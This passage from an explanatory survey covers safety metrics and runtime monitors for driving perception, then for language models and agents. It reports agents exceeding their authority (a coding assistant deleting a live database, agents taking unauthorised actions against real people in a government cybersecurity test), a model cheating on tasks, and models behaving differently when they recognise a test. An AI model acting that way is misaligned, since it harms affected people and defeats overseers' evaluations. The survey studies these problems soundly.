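When a new error is sorted together with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This proof does not depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution, whereas Morikawa and Matsubara's distance example required normally distributed errors.

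The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new examples is equally probable. Independent examples drawn from the same conditions meet this requirement, but examples from a winter drive after a summer calibration do not, nor does a sequence of nearly identical images of one man.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over many calibration sets and new inputs. If 10% of pedestrians appear at dusk, the range could be right every time by day and only 90% of the time at dusk, and the average would still be 99%. If the van moved to a route where half the pedestrians appear at dusk, the average would fall to 95%. Calibrating separately for dusk would help, but it requires more data from dusk. To tolerate only 5 errors in 100,000, the makers would need at least 19,999 examples. With fewer, the only range that meets the guarantee is infinite, which is useless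 to the van.

### SelfOracle

Another approach is to run a separate monitor alongside the component. Most monitors only raise an alarm, whereas perception contracts can be used to correct an output before the controller receives it. Researchers usually judge monitors by their detection rate, their false alarms and how long before the misbehaviour they raise the alarm.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example called SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the driving model may not handle the scene reliably. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold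 so that only 5% or 1% of normal images should exceed it. They averaged the error over several images so that a single odd one would not trigger an alarm.

They tested three driving models on three simulated tracks, in normal conditions and in seven combinations of changing light, rain, snow and fog. This gave 72 simulations of two laps each. They ran the monitor afterwards on the recorded images, so no alarm ever affected the driving. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The version behind their main result performed as follows:

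| False-alarm target | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Correct alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at that setting. With three-second windows, 4.6% means roughly 50 false alarms an hour. Misbehaviour was also common in the test, following about 6% of the windows. If it followed only one window in 10,000, about one alarm in 600 would be correct, even with the same detection rate.

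Stocco and colleagues report warnings up to six seconds ahead but urge care with this result because they designed the conditions to worsen gradually, so images looked unusual long before a crash.

According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that its only connection with the driving model is their shared training set. SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the model is wrong. For example, a man in a dark coat covers few pixels, so SelfOracle's autoencoder may reconstruct the street at dusk accurately even when the detector misses him.

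The difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs also matters outside driving. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors of unfamiliar inputs on a network that estimates the position of an electric motor. Ideally, a detector would ignore disturbances that the network tolerates and flag those that spoil its estimates, but none did this for every disturbance. Even the best detector for a constant offset in the sensor readings performed inadequately, so the paper recommends adding checks on the rest of the system.

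### Newer monitors and the unit of a false alarm

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) present a monitor that reads the messages between the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. It estimates the chance of a collision within the next three seconds. They tested it in simulation, with cars cutting in on a highway and crossing traffic at an intersection.

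They set its thresholds to give false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames. A frame is a single moment in the recording, and one flagged frame was enough to put an alarm on a whole run. The counts of safe runs below follow from their figures for precision:

| Scenario | Target per frame | Collisions flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
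| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

With a false-alarm target of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm in most of the safe runs. Time to collision was an even worse warning at the intersection, where it flagged all 99 collisions only because it flagged every run. A monitor modelled on SelfOracle, but using Apollo's messages instead of images, flagged 24 of the 25 highway collisions and all 50 safe runs.

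The median warning time at the 5% setting was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues note that a longer warning time isn't always better, because a very early alarm may come before there is good evidence of danger. At least half of the highway warnings came before the three-second window in which the researchers labelled frames as unsafe.

They also looked for the monitor's blind spots by generating new simulated traffic around the cases it had judged worst, and then retrained it. At the 5% setting, the retrained monitor flagged 31% of the dangerous frames it had previously missed on the highway and 48% of those it had missed at the intersection. This is a useful way to reduce shared blind spots, though it can find only dangers the simulator can produce.

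*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors on newer driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. On 15 difficult, unsafe cases, SelfOracle flagged one or two, depending on the version, and a simple rule about following distance flagged four. The paper's own approach checks whether the path matches the written reasoning. This check could not detect the danger in five of the 15 cases, because the unsafe path matched the reasoning.

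### The Connected Dependability Cage

A monitor can also compare components that work differently. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a function monitor that compares the objects found by several perception models, such as one that uses a camera and one that uses lidar, a laser scanner. To avoid alarms about disagreements too far away to matter, the monitor checks only objects inside a safe zone, which it calculates from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. If two models differ by more than a limit derived from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises a safety flag, and the vehicle can exclude a model or stop.

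In a car park test, a box with a picture of a car on it was placed in the way of a Volkswagen ID.3. The camera model labelled the picture a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor flagged the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

A separate anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. It flagged a person lying on the ground, and the car stopped. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model with the recorded scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged it.

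These tests show that the monitors can work, but Aslam and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also have not yet validated the planned switch to a simpler perception system without AI. The design calls for a majority vote, but their test used only two models, so when the models disagreed there was no way to tell which one was wrong. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence that they are right if both tend to miss the same people.

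### Detected in time, and acted on

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the vehicle can still avoid the harm. Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, simulated a small car crossing the paths of six others, and counted an alarm only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent a crash. The car's controller was not a learned component, but the measure would work equally well for one.

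All 309 collisions that braking could have prevented triggered at least one alarm, but only 231 did so in time. The detection rate was therefore 75%, or 100% if late alarms are counted. For 85 of the collisions, only the new alarm being tested came in time. When these runs were repeated with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided 82 of the crashes. Braking at other moments has not yet been tested for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this success depends on the alarm's timing.

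The vehicle must also act on the warning. In one encounter with crossing animals in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based monitor signaled the car to brake, but the software that chooses between plans scored the original plan higher. The car kept going, and later braking did not prevent collisions. SINTEF similarly notes that the value of detecting a hardware fault depends on whether the system shuts down automatically or waits for an operator to respond.

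For the van, suppose the monitor flags 90% of dangerous errors, 80% of those flags come in time, and the van responds correctly to 95% of the timely ones. The safeguards then stop 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of dangerous errors. About 16 dangerous errors in 100,000 get through, compared with 5 in 100,000 if every flagged error were stopped.

### The cost of caution

Making a monitor stricter usually catches more errors but also interrupts more safe driving. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a system will stay safe and raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold. The monitor flagged none of the safe driving runs at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7.

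Looking further ahead can also increase false rejections. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the false rejection rate on fault-free runs rose from 1% to 11% as the monitor looked up to six steps ahead, then fell to 2% at eight steps. The fall may be due to chance, because the success rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

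False alarms can be dangerous if the vehicle brakes at every alarm, although Stocco and colleagues treat them only as a discomfort. Suppose that, among 100,000 encounters, a monitor stops 45 dangerous errors and brakes needlessly in 5% of the rest. If one in 100 of these roughly 5,000 needless stops leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes about 50 collisions and prevents at most 45. The monitor may still be worthwhile if the collisions it prevents would have killed pedestrians and the ones it causes only dent bumpers, so the comparison should include severity as well as counts.

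Stopping works well for the pressurised tank because a stopped plant is usually safe. But Rausand notes that some situations are safe only while something keeps controlling the equipment, and a van in fast traffic is one of them. If the monitor suddenly hands control to a person who has been reading, the van may have no competent driver for several seconds. Pai allowed three seconds for a pilot to react to an alert. Half of the warnings from Cheng and colleagues' monitor at the intersection came 2.8 seconds or less before the collision, which is too late for a driver who needs three seconds to react.

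## How are the misbehaviours of language models and agents measured?

Testing a pedestrian detector is laborious but simple in principle, because a person is either in the picture or not. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, replies in free text to almost any request. An agent is a language model that can also use software tools, for example to search the web, run code or issue a refund. Both can misbehave when nothing in them is broken, as the van can. Researchers have to decide what counts as misbehaviour before they can measure how often it happens and how bad it is.

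### Open-ended work

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition does not transfer directly to agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. For example, an airline's customer-service agent might correctly change a booking for the account holder but skip the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The next caller might have guessed the reference. Agents also have no fixed operational profile, since they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing them. Their conditions of use also shift as the surrounding software and data change.

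The severity of a mistake depends on what the model can access. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that tools turn a model's errors into changes in the world. If a chatbot suggests the wrong command for tidying a database, the user may notice before running it, whereas an agent with access to the database runs it straight away. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

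Text alone can also do harm if someone relies on it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. For 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. The designers of 14 of these justified the levels, for instance by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The designers of the other 22 relied on their own judgement, used labels from a language model or gave no reason.

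Like plain recall, a pass rate ignores severity, so an insulting joke and detailed help with a crime each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues also object to calling such a rate the probability of unsafe behaviour. The test prompts are not a random sample of users' messages, so the rate describes only how the model responds to those prompts.

Most of the tests are also narrow. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model receives one message and gives one reply. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a person can spread a harmful aim over many harmless-looking messages, so a conversation can become unsafe even if such a test would flag none of its individual exchanges. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of the benchmarks as tests for already documented risks, and only two as searches for unforeseen failures. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

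### How common is each request?

A benchmark with as many questions about self-harm as about sexual content treats the two as equally common in use. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The last column below shows their results recalculated.

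| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two published results do not follow from the formula. An appendix to the same paper lists these two refusal rates the other way round, 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, which are the published results in the opposite rows. The main table therefore probably has both the refusal rates and the results in the wrong rows. The paper's text then uses violence as its example of a high exposure, although the exposure for sexual content is six to ten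 times higher.

The general point still holds after the correction. The model refuses at least 80% of requests in every category, but the adjusted frequencies differ by a factor of up to about 1,000.

Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, because every model's failure rate gets the same weight, but it isn't always true of a total over several categories. Their appendix includes two other models from 2024:

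| Model | Mean refusal rate over the four categories | Sum of the adjusted frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.851 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.829 | 0.014 |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more often on a simple average, but it refuses less often on sexual content, the most common category, so its total is higher after weighting.

The adjustment relies on WildChat, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is not a representative sample of users. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests in the same category. If benchmark designers choose unusually blatant prompts, the model may refuse those and answer the milder ones that people send.

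### From an answer to a harm

A model that doesn't refuse a request may still cause no harm, because its reply may be useless or the user may be writing a novel. If both inputs are right, the adjusted figure is therefore an upper limit on how often a request in these categories leads to a harmful reply. It doesn't account for severity. Yu and colleagues note that doubling the failure rate for extremist content could more than double the harm, because some harms spread through society.

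They follow one kind of failure, copyright infringement, all the way to a sum of money. Their imaginary platform has 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million requests a year. About 1% of the requests try to get round a model's safeguards, and GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of such attempts. About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the number of court cases and takedown notices. Before any money enters the calculation,

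3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 = 219 failures a year

219 × 0.002 = 0.44 lawsuits a year

A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000. They call the estimate illustrative. One of its inputs is clearly too high, because most attempts to bypass safeguards don't involve copyright.

But the severity figure is too low. The formula requires the average award, and $31,591 is the mean on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award. A few huge awards pull the average far above it. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, their average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost rises to nearly $180,000.

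Multiplying by exposure can also mislead someone comparing models. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from poor replies to American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In the most serious type of scenario, they put the total for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave an inadequate reply 12.5% of the time. The total was higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude, a ratio of about 20. Per conversation, the estimated harm was about a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A health agency might need the total, but somebody choosing between the models needs the figure per conversation.

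### Compliance and harm scores

Rabanser and colleagues measure frequency and severity separately for agents. They start from a list of constraints and look for violations in the record of each run, where a run is one attempt at one task. They then calculate:

- The compliance score, C, is the share of runs without a violation.
- The harm score, H, is 1 minus the average severity of the runs that do contain a violation. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a run contains several, only the worst counts.

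Higher is better for both scores. The risk is the product of their complements, and the safety score is what remains:

risk = (1 − C) × (1 − H)

safety = 1 − risk

Because H ignores the clean runs, a rare but severe violation does not disappear among thousands of harmless runs.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In the first test set, τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. The second set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times. A language model, GPT-4o, then checked the records for violations such as exposing another customer's data, cancelling a booking without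 permission, refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

The newest models had markedly fewer violations than older ones. Wrong amounts of money were the most common violation in the airline tasks, and high-severity violations were rare. But two years of new models brought only small improvements in overall reliability, which the researchers calculate from consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures.

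Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a page of results from the same project, gives the scores of a small model from 2024 on the airline tasks. Its compliance score is 0.669 and its harm score is 0.419, so

risk = (1 − 0.669) × (1 − 0.419) = 0.331 × 0.581 = 0.192

and its safety score is 0.808. With 26 tasks and five runs each, a compliance score of 0.669 means that 43 of the 130 runs contained a violation. Their average severity was 0.581, slightly worse than medium.

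Two agents can get the same safety score for different reasons. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks 13 agents, and three of them score 0.93, including these two:

| Agent | Compliance | Harm score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth in the ranking | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.070 |
| Seventh in the ranking | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072 |

The seventh agent breaks the rules less often but does more damage when it does.

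Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their safety score has the same weakness, since it is based on expected severity, which is also an average. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, as does one with a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. The severity scale also stops at 1, so deleting a company's only copy of its records counts as no more than four low-severity violations. Publishing C and H separately helps, but publishing the number of runs at each severity level would be better.

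### How much do these scores depend on the judge?

The severity weights depend on how the researchers convert GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions label scores of 3.5 to 5.5 as medium, 6 to 8 as high and 8.5 to 10 as critical. The researchers move each label down one level, so an error that GPT-4o rated "high", such as exposing personal data, gets the medium weight of 0.5. If they had kept the labels and given both high and critical errors a weight of 1, this error would have counted twice as much.

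A good agent commits very few violations whose severity can be judged. The top agent on the airline tasks has a compliance score of 0.99, which corresponds to one violation in 130 runs, so its harm score of 0.50 is based on one event. Even if the runs were independent, its true violation rate could be from 0.02% to 4.2%. On Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, the 11 highest-ranked agents have compliance scores between 0.98 and 1.00, but their harm scores range from 0.33 to 1.00. These differences in harm scores may reflect one or two violations.

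Mistakes by the judge matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, and the judge catches 90% of these violations but also flags 2% of the clean runs. The measured rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.029

which is almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged runs are clean. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on a language model as a limitation and plan to check its judgements against people's. In the mental-health study, a language model agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, which is a low figure for measuring failure rates of around 12%.

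Errors in the tasks can have a similar effect. On Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the 24 faulty tasks, the best compliance score is 0.95 instead of 0.99. Some of that gap may have other causes, because the two versions contain different tasks.

Repeated runs matter too, because an agent can behave differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues switched off random word choice where they could, but results still varied from run to run. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its attempts at a task, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five runs still have a 33% chance. Because all five runs concern the same customer and request, they are not independent samples of the agent's work.

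### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In July 2026 it found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken actions that it had not authorised, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that its investigation found no resulting harm. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same events give several different rates:

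| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |
| Runs with at least one action | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 with at least one | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with at least one | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Runs of the five other models with at least one | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The 8% rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it does not describe any particular model. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of 21%. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained line of activity. As with the 30 images of one man, counting these actions separately exaggerates the number of incidents, so the share of runs is the better measure.

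That share is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be 10% to 36%, and the combined rate for the five other models could be as high as 7%. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has since run simulations and found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions of one kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such simulations are a better basis for comparing models because testers can put each model in the same situation many times without risk to outsiders.

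The rule for scoring misbehaviour can also change a measure of ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR calculated the result in three ways:

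| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. METR does not consider any of them robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. For safety purposes, the third treatment is the worst, since it counts breaking a rule as success. METR also believes the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so a reported cheating rate should include a description of both.

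### Forecasting rare behaviours

Popular language models answer billions of requests a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless answers show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which would still allow three million failures in a billion requests.

A model that picks its words partly at random may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Instead of recording one answer per request, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. Requests that all look safe after one answer can have very different elicitation probabilities, and those with the highest account for much of the unwanted behaviour.

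The researchers then forecast how high this probability will be for the riskiest request in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln Q(n))

and assume that at the top end this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

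A straight line for ψ means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again at each step:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request |
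|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no failure. But the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using requests for dangerous information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they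 could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Errors this large are a risk of any forecast that depends on ten data points, since one unusual request can tilt the fitted line.

The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. That may hold for a few weeks after a trial with real users, but people who want to misuse a model look for new approaches when the old ones fail. The method would be even harder to apply to agents, because estimating one elicitation probability could require thousands of runs of a task that takes several hours.

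### Models that recognise a test

The van's detector gives the same output for the same image on a test track and in the street, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an unlikely story or an artificial file system. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from earlier experiments that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another.

The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, t its misbehaviour rate in those runs and u its rate when it does not recognise a test. Then

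measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those runs, but in 2% of runs otherwise, the measured rate is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0029

or 0.29%, about a seventh of the 2% to expect in use. More testing doesn't help. After 100,000 runs the 95% interval would be 0.26% to 0.32%, which is precise and wrong. The same bias affects compliance scores and forecasts of rare behaviour, since they start from the same test runs.

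A model may also behave worse in a test than outside one if it thinks the scenario is a game and doesn't know that real people are involved. AISI is not certain when the agents in its July test understood that their actions were real, and calls its analysis so far a mixed picture. The 21% for Mythos 5 could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how the model would behave in the same situation outside a test.

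Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can check it for signs that the model recognises a test. METR found substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, though it did not estimate the effect on the results. An evaluator could compare the misbehaviour rate in runs where the model mentions a test with the rate in runs where it does not. A difference would not prove that recognition was the cause, because the most artificial tasks may also be the hardest, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

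METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. OpenAI does not train its models to change their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. If the measured rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, for example, METR says it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or had become better at evading the monitors.

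## Do these metrics predict safety in operation?

A new pedestrian detector may also beat the old one on danger-weighted recall without reducing the number of people the vans hit. Testing whether a better score means a safer van requires data on harm or near misses, which are scarce and come mostly from simulators.

### What counts as validation?

A component metric is a valid guide to safety if it ranks systems by the harm they cause or predicts how much harm they will cause. To test this, its designers have to fix the formula and its settings before they see the outcomes, and the outcomes have to come from systems and conditions that were not used in the design. Otherwise a good fit may be luck. If a team tries ten useless and unrelated formulas on the same crash data, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

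A metric that ranks two detectors correctly is enough for a company choosing between them, but an engineer who has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL) also needs the predicted number of dangerous failures to be accurate.

Philion and colleagues found that planning KL-divergence agrees with human judgments. Such agreement is weaker evidence that a metric predicts safety than agreement with outcomes in operation, because people can misjudge danger and a metric based on the same intuitions will have the same errors. Agreement with another metric is weaker still, since both may be wrong.

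A demonstration on chosen cases doesn't validate a metric. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their metric on accident scenarios, using sensor models they had designed to produce dangerous misses. Such a test can show that the score falls when it should, but not that detectors with higher scores have fewer accidents.

A component metric could predict a system's safety, much as blood pressure predicts strokes, even if safety belongs to the whole system. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar, call a safety metric for a component a contradiction for that reason and prefer the term "performance metric". Their objection to the term is fair. They also call for immediate work on how component metrics relate to vehicle safety.

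### Steering networks that scored well and crashed

The early studies tested networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle. An offline test compares the network's angle with an expert's on recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the network steers the car.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 such networks for CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured steering errors on recorded drives, then had the networks attempt 25 trips through a simulated town with traffic. The table gives the correlation between offline error and the share of trips completed, for the half of the networks that did best offline. A value of 1 would mean that offline error perfectly predicted the share of trips completed.

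| Offline measure | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, forward camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right, forward camera | 0.65 |

Better test data helped most in predicting safety in operation. An expert driver rarely drifts out of lane, so ordinary recordings contain few views from a car that needs to steer back. Side cameras and deliberate disturbances supply such views.

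Weighting errors by speed did not improve the correlation, even though a steering mistake takes a fast car further off course than a slow one. Any severity metric could have the same problem, because a weighting can make physical sense without improving predictions.

Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The network that crashed made brief, large mistakes while turning that don't show up in an average over thousands of images.

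How well a metric predicts performance also depends on the outcome chosen. The average distance between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement, had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of trips completed but only 0.44 with average progress towards the goal. A metric that predicts progress well could therefore be a poor predictor of safety.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq et al., 2021) compared pass/fail verdicts from offline and closed-loop tests instead of averages. The study ran three public steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

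| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed in closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The networks passed offline tests in 194 scenarios, but in 150 of these (77%) the car then strayed too far. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree, but small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which offline results could be trusted, but their best rule was right only 71% of the time.

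These results probably overstate the problem. The 2.5-degree limit assumes a speed of 30 km/h and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds, and more networks would have failed offline under a stricter limit. The networks were also trained on real video but had to drive in simulated rain, snow and fog. They failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop tests, so the study provides little evidence about networks good enough to use. The detector study described next reports that a later replication with improved methods found a closer link between offline and closed-loop results.

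### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the severity metrics in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave 16 detectors. They then used each detector, with the same planner, to drive the same simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

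| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Shift at the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Giving near objects more weight improved predictions of collisions. But it worsened predictions of the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

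The two planner-based metrics did worst at predicting collisions, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Both measure how far detection errors move the planned path. They may have done poorly because a harmless detour can move the path further than a dangerous failure to brake. Both are simpler than planning KL-divergence, so the study did not test that metric directly. Schreier and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on planner-based metrics alone.

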